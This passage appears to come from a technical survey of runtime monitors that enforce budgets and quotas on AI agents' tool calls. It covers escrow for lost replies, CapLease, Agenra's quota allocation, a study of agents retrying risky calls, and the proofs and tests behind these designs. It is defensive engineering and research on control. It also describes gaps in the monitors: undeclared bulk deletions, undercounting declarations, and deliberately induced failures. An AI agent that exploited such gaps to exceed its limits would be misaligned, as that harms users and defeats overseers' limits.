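Suppose the monitor sets aside 1,000 for c3 and no reply arrives. After a while it assumes the payment failed and restores the balance to 1,500. It then admits c6 and sets aside 1,000 again. If the bank was just slow, c3 still goes through, and the agent has spent 3,000. Zhu and Wang point out that a longer waiting time doesn't solve this. When the time runs out, the monitor has the same information whether the payment never happened or only the reply got lost.

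Their protocol keeps the money charged until somebody can prove what happened. Every unit of the budget is always in one of six states:

| State | Meaning | After c3 gets no reply |
|---|---|---|
| available | free to spend | 500 |
| in transit | on its way to another agent | 0 |
| reserved | set aside for a call that hasn't gone out | 0 |
| quarantined | set aside for a call that may have taken effect | 1,000 |
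| committed | spent | 1,000 |
| forfeited | given up because nobody can settle the case | 0 |

The six amounts always add up to the 2,500 that the agent started with. A quarantined amount becomes available again only with a signed certificate from the gateway in front of the tool. The certificate must establish that the gateway never accepted the call and will refuse it if it arrives later. The refusal is necessary because a delayed request may still be on the network.

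Zhu and Wang prove that the budget holds under these rules if every payment goes through such a gateway and the gateway can enforce a maximum charge. They tested the design with model checking and simulated crashes of two processes, but not in a deployed system. Many ordinary tools can't issue such certificates, so a series of lost replies could tie up most of a budget. *AID-Guard* (2026), another authorization system for agents, also doesn't treat a missing response as evidence that nothing happened.

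Agents make the problem worse by trying again. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, gave models from three families 282 risky actions, such as payments and messages, and left the outcome uncertain in four different ways. In 10,152 runs, the agents requested an equivalent call again 39.8% of the time:

| What the agent experienced | Repeated the call |
|---|---|
| lost acknowledgement | 58% |
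| timeout | 46% |
| ambiguous result | 31% |
| delegation or restart | 24% |

These are repeated requests, not duplicate payments, and the researchers created the uncertainty on purpose. Still, these repeats suggest that a monitor should expect a retry after almost any unclear result.

Xu and colleagues' own system, CapLease, ties a budget of $b$ uses to one confirmation by the user. Before a call runs, CapLease marks one use as taken in an indivisible step, so two simultaneous requests can't both get it. A retry after a lost reply continues with the same use and sends the tool the same key. If the tool recognises the key, it returns the earlier result instead of paying again. This gives

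$$\text{effects} \le \text{admitted uses} \le \text{issued uses} \le b.$$

The first inequality depends on the tool. If it ignores the key, one admitted use can still produce two payments.

CapLease can treat a genuine repeat as a retry, much as Datalog merged equal payments. Calls c1 and c6 both pay 1,000 to A, so under a single-use confirmation, c6 looks like a retry of c1. To make both payments, the agent needs a second confirmation or one that allows two uses. Merging the two calls in a Datalog sum made the policy too lenient, but here it blocks a payment that the user may have wanted, which is usually less harmful.

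### Permissions with quotas in Agenra

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, present an agent policy language in which permissions carry quotas. The part that checks calls is written in Lean, a programming language in which researchers can also prove properties of the code. A limit of three deletions for the sample run could look like this:

```
contract clean_up {
  user:        [ file.delete("f1", "f2", "f3") { quota: 3 } ]
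  application: [ file.delete("f1", "f2", "f3") { quota: 3 } ]
}
```

The first list contains what the user has permitted for this task, and the second sets an upper limit for the application. Each list has its own counters, and a call must be allowed by both lists. If an author leaves out the quota, it defaults to one.

Agenra handles a call in four steps:

1. It looks up the effects that the application has declared for the tool, such as deleting the file named in the call.
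2. For each effect, it goes through each list from the top and reserves one unit of the first permission that matches and has a unit left. Shivakumar and colleagues call this first-fit allocation.
3. If every effect finds a permission on both lists and the call passes all other checks, Agenra commits the charges. Otherwise it discards every reservation.
4. The tool runs. If it fails, Agenra doesn't return the units.

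Under this policy, the four deletion attempts use the quota as follows:

| Call | Units before | Verdict | Result | Units after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c2, f1 | 3 | allow | deleted | 2 |
| c4, f2 | 2 | allow | failed | 1 |
| c5, f2 | 1 | allow | deleted | 0 |
| c7, f3 | 0 | refuse | none | 0 |

The failed call c4 uses up a unit, so f3 is not deleted even though the agent has deleted only two files. If the application's quota were 2, Agenra would already refuse c5, and the user's list would keep its last unit because Agenra takes a unit from both lists or from neither.

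Charging failed calls to the quota avoids refunding a call that actually took effect. It also stops an agent from retrying forever. But a few failures can use up the quota before the agent has done its work, and an attacker who can make deletions fail could cause this deliberately. Dyad, an open-source app builder that Shivakumar and colleagues examined, instead returns a failed message to the user's free quota. A wrong refund there gives away one free message, whereas a wrong refund for a payment can cost the full amount. For payments and deletions, charging for failures is the better default unless the tool can prove that the call had no effect.

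An Agenra quota counts uses rather than money. As with Invariant Labs' rules, a policy can cap the size of each payment and the number of payments, but a single quota can't add up different amounts as escrow does. The quota also has no time window, so waiting doesn't restore it. Its counter resets at the start of each task.

### Wider permissions that allow less

First-fit allocation can have surprising effects when permissions overlap. Shivakumar and colleagues start with a task that may delete two objects, A and B, once each. The first permission covers one deletion of B, and the second covers one deletion of A. An author then widens the first permission to cover either object:

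| Deletions requested | Before: first B, second A | After: first A or B, second A |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | both allowed | B refused |
| B, then A | both allowed | both allowed |
| A, then A | second refused | both allowed |

Under the wider policy, deleting A uses up the first permission, because that permission now matches A and comes first. The second permission doesn't cover B, so the agent can no longer delete B, which breaks a legitimate workflow. The second permission also lets the agent delete A again, which the old policy prevented.

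Simple tests can miss both problems. Each deletion that the old policy allowed is still possible on its own, and a trial run that deletes B first succeeds. Shivakumar and colleagues checked six workflows, including batches that delete both objects in one call. The change broke the two in which A came before B.

In this case, the author can fix the workflow by moving the permission for A to the top. Deleting A then uses the narrow permission and leaves the wider one for B. But A can still be deleted twice, because two permissions cover it and each has its own quota. To prevent that, the policy needs a separate limit for each object.

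### No allocator can serve every future

Reordering doesn't always help. Suppose one permission covers a single deletion of A or B, and another covers a single deletion of A or C. The agent first asks to delete A. Its next request may be for B or for C, and the policy has enough permissions for either pair:

- If the monitor charges A to the permission for A or B, it can't serve a later request for B.
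- If it charges A to the permission for A or C, it can't serve a later request for C.

When the monitor chooses, it has seen only the request for A, which is the same in both cases. One of the two workflows therefore fails whatever fixed rule the monitor follows. So no allocator can complete every workflow for which the policy has enough permissions if it chooses from past calls alone and can't change its choice later. Shivakumar and colleagues credit this result to Adam Barth and John Mitchell, who proved it in 2006 for digital-rights licences, such as permissions to play a song a limited number of times. *Agenra* adds a machine-checked proof in Lean.

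The proof depends on charges being final. A monitor could instead record that the agent has deleted A without yet choosing which permission to charge. If B came next, the monitor would charge A to the permission for A or C, and if C came next, to the other one. At each call, it would only have to check whether some assignment of permissions covers all the calls so far. This would also fix the broken workflow in the earlier puzzle, but the agent could still delete A twice. Shivakumar and colleagues keep first-fit because it ties each charge to a specific permission and lets the author decide the order.

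None of this affects the sample run, whose deletion limit is a single permission. An author who can write a limit as one pool, or as permissions that don't overlap, avoids the problem.

### Testing changes to a policy

Some overlap is intentional, so Shivakumar and colleagues also developed checks for policy changes. A change *preserves* the workflows if the new policy allows every sequence of calls that the old one allowed, assuming the tools return the same results. Raising a quota, adding a permission at the end of a list, and swapping two neighbouring permissions that never match the same effect all preserve the workflows.

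The argument for raising a quota compares the two policies call by call. Let $r_i$ be the units left in permission $i$ under the old policy and $r'_i$ the units left under the new one. At the start, $r'_i \ge r_i$ for every $i$. Suppose the old policy charges permission $j$. The new policy then charges some permission $k$ that is no further down the list:

- If $k = j$, both policies lose one unit there, so the inequality still holds.
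- If $k$ comes before $j$, the old policy must have skipped $k$ because it was empty, so $r_k = 0$. The new policy has at least 0 units left in $k$ after the charge. In $j$, only the old policy loses a unit.

Either way, the new policy never has less quota left than the old one, so it can allow every call the old policy allowed. The argument requires each permission to match the same effects as before, so it doesn't cover the widened permission in the puzzle.

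For the evaluation, they wrote 51 changes, including all 24 orders of a list of four permissions. A separate program that explored every allowed sequence found that 21 of the changes preserved all workflows and 30 didn't. The checks certified exactly those 21. The three simple kinds of change accounted for 16 of them. For the other five, Lean checked a more general comparison of the old and new counters. The researchers point out that they wrote the changes themselves, so the perfect score doesn't show how the checks would do on changes from real projects.

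They did test one real change, in which Dyad raised its free quota from five messages to ten. The checks certified the change, but only for a simplified model that leaves out Dyad's refunds for failed messages and its timed quota resets.

A certified change can still be unsafe. In another Agenra example, a quota lets an agent send a report once. Raising the quota to two preserves every old workflow but also allows a second send. Agenra therefore has a separate search for forbidden sequences. The search found the second send, but its running time grows quickly with sequence length. With the original quota, it took 0.8 seconds for sequences of up to six events and 154 seconds for up to eight. It also ends a sequence at the first failed call, so it wouldn't explore the retry c5 after c4.

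### One call at a time

The proofs about Agenra assume each call finishes before the next begins. The program enforces this with a lock that it holds until it has processed the tool's result. If the agent requests c3 and c6 together, one waits, so the race can't occur.

This is stricter than a quota requires. Since Agenra commits the charge before the tool runs, it could release the lock at that point and let the tools run in parallel, as escrow does. But a tool's result can affect later decisions in other ways. For example, a permission may allow a message only to an address that a certain lookup returns. If the lookup and the message ran at the same time, the verdict on the message would depend on which finished first. The proofs don't cover such overlaps.

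The lock belongs to one running copy of Agenra. If ten sub-agents each had their own copy with a quota of three, they could delete 30 files in total. To keep the total to three, they would have to share one copy and wait for each other, or divide the quota as replicas divide the rights of a bounded counter. AgentCore has a similar trade-off, because it orders requests within a session but not between sessions.

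### What a unit should stand for

A limit on the number of calls gives little protection if one call can delete a whole database, so Agenra counts effects instead. If a deletion tool takes a list of files, the application can declare one deletion for each entry. A call that names f1, f2 and f3 then uses three units of the quota. If only two units remain, Agenra rejects the whole call rather than deleting part of the list. It also counts repeated entries, so a message that lists the same address twice uses two units.

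The charge is only as accurate as the declaration. In one of Shivakumar and colleagues' tests, a batch tool performed more deletions than its declaration listed, and the monitor let the extra deletion through. A declaration is also limited to what the call contains. The inbox-emptying incident at the start of 2026 involved bulk commands such as "everything older than a given date", which don't name the messages they will delete. If the application declares such a command as one effect, it is charged as one unit however many messages it deletes.

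One solution is to make the agent list the messages first and pass their identifiers to the deletion tool. Another is to reserve a maximum. Zhu and Wang's protocol requires every call to have a maximum charge that the gateway can enforce, and it treats a bulk operation as a single effect whose receipt reports the full charge. If the tool stops after 20 messages, a command could then reserve 20 units. If it deleted only 12 messages, the receipt would free the other 8 units.

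When costs are hard to predict, reserving a maximum can block calls that the budget would cover. Khan's library reserves money before each call to a language model, when the length of the answer, and therefore the cost, is still unknown. Its default estimate is four to six times the actual cost. At five times, a call that would cost 400 needs a reservation of 2,000, so it can't run with 1,500 left. An estimate that adapts to earlier calls reduced the typical reservation to about twice the cost. Too low an estimate is worse, because the call can then exceed the budget. This can happen with reasoning models, since some providers also charge for hidden text that the limit on the answer's length doesn't cover.

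An estimate of this kind doesn't help with a tool that erases an entire database. If an author declared it as one deletion, a limit of three would allow the call. The policy should give that tool its own permission, with a quota of zero or a requirement that a person approve the call.
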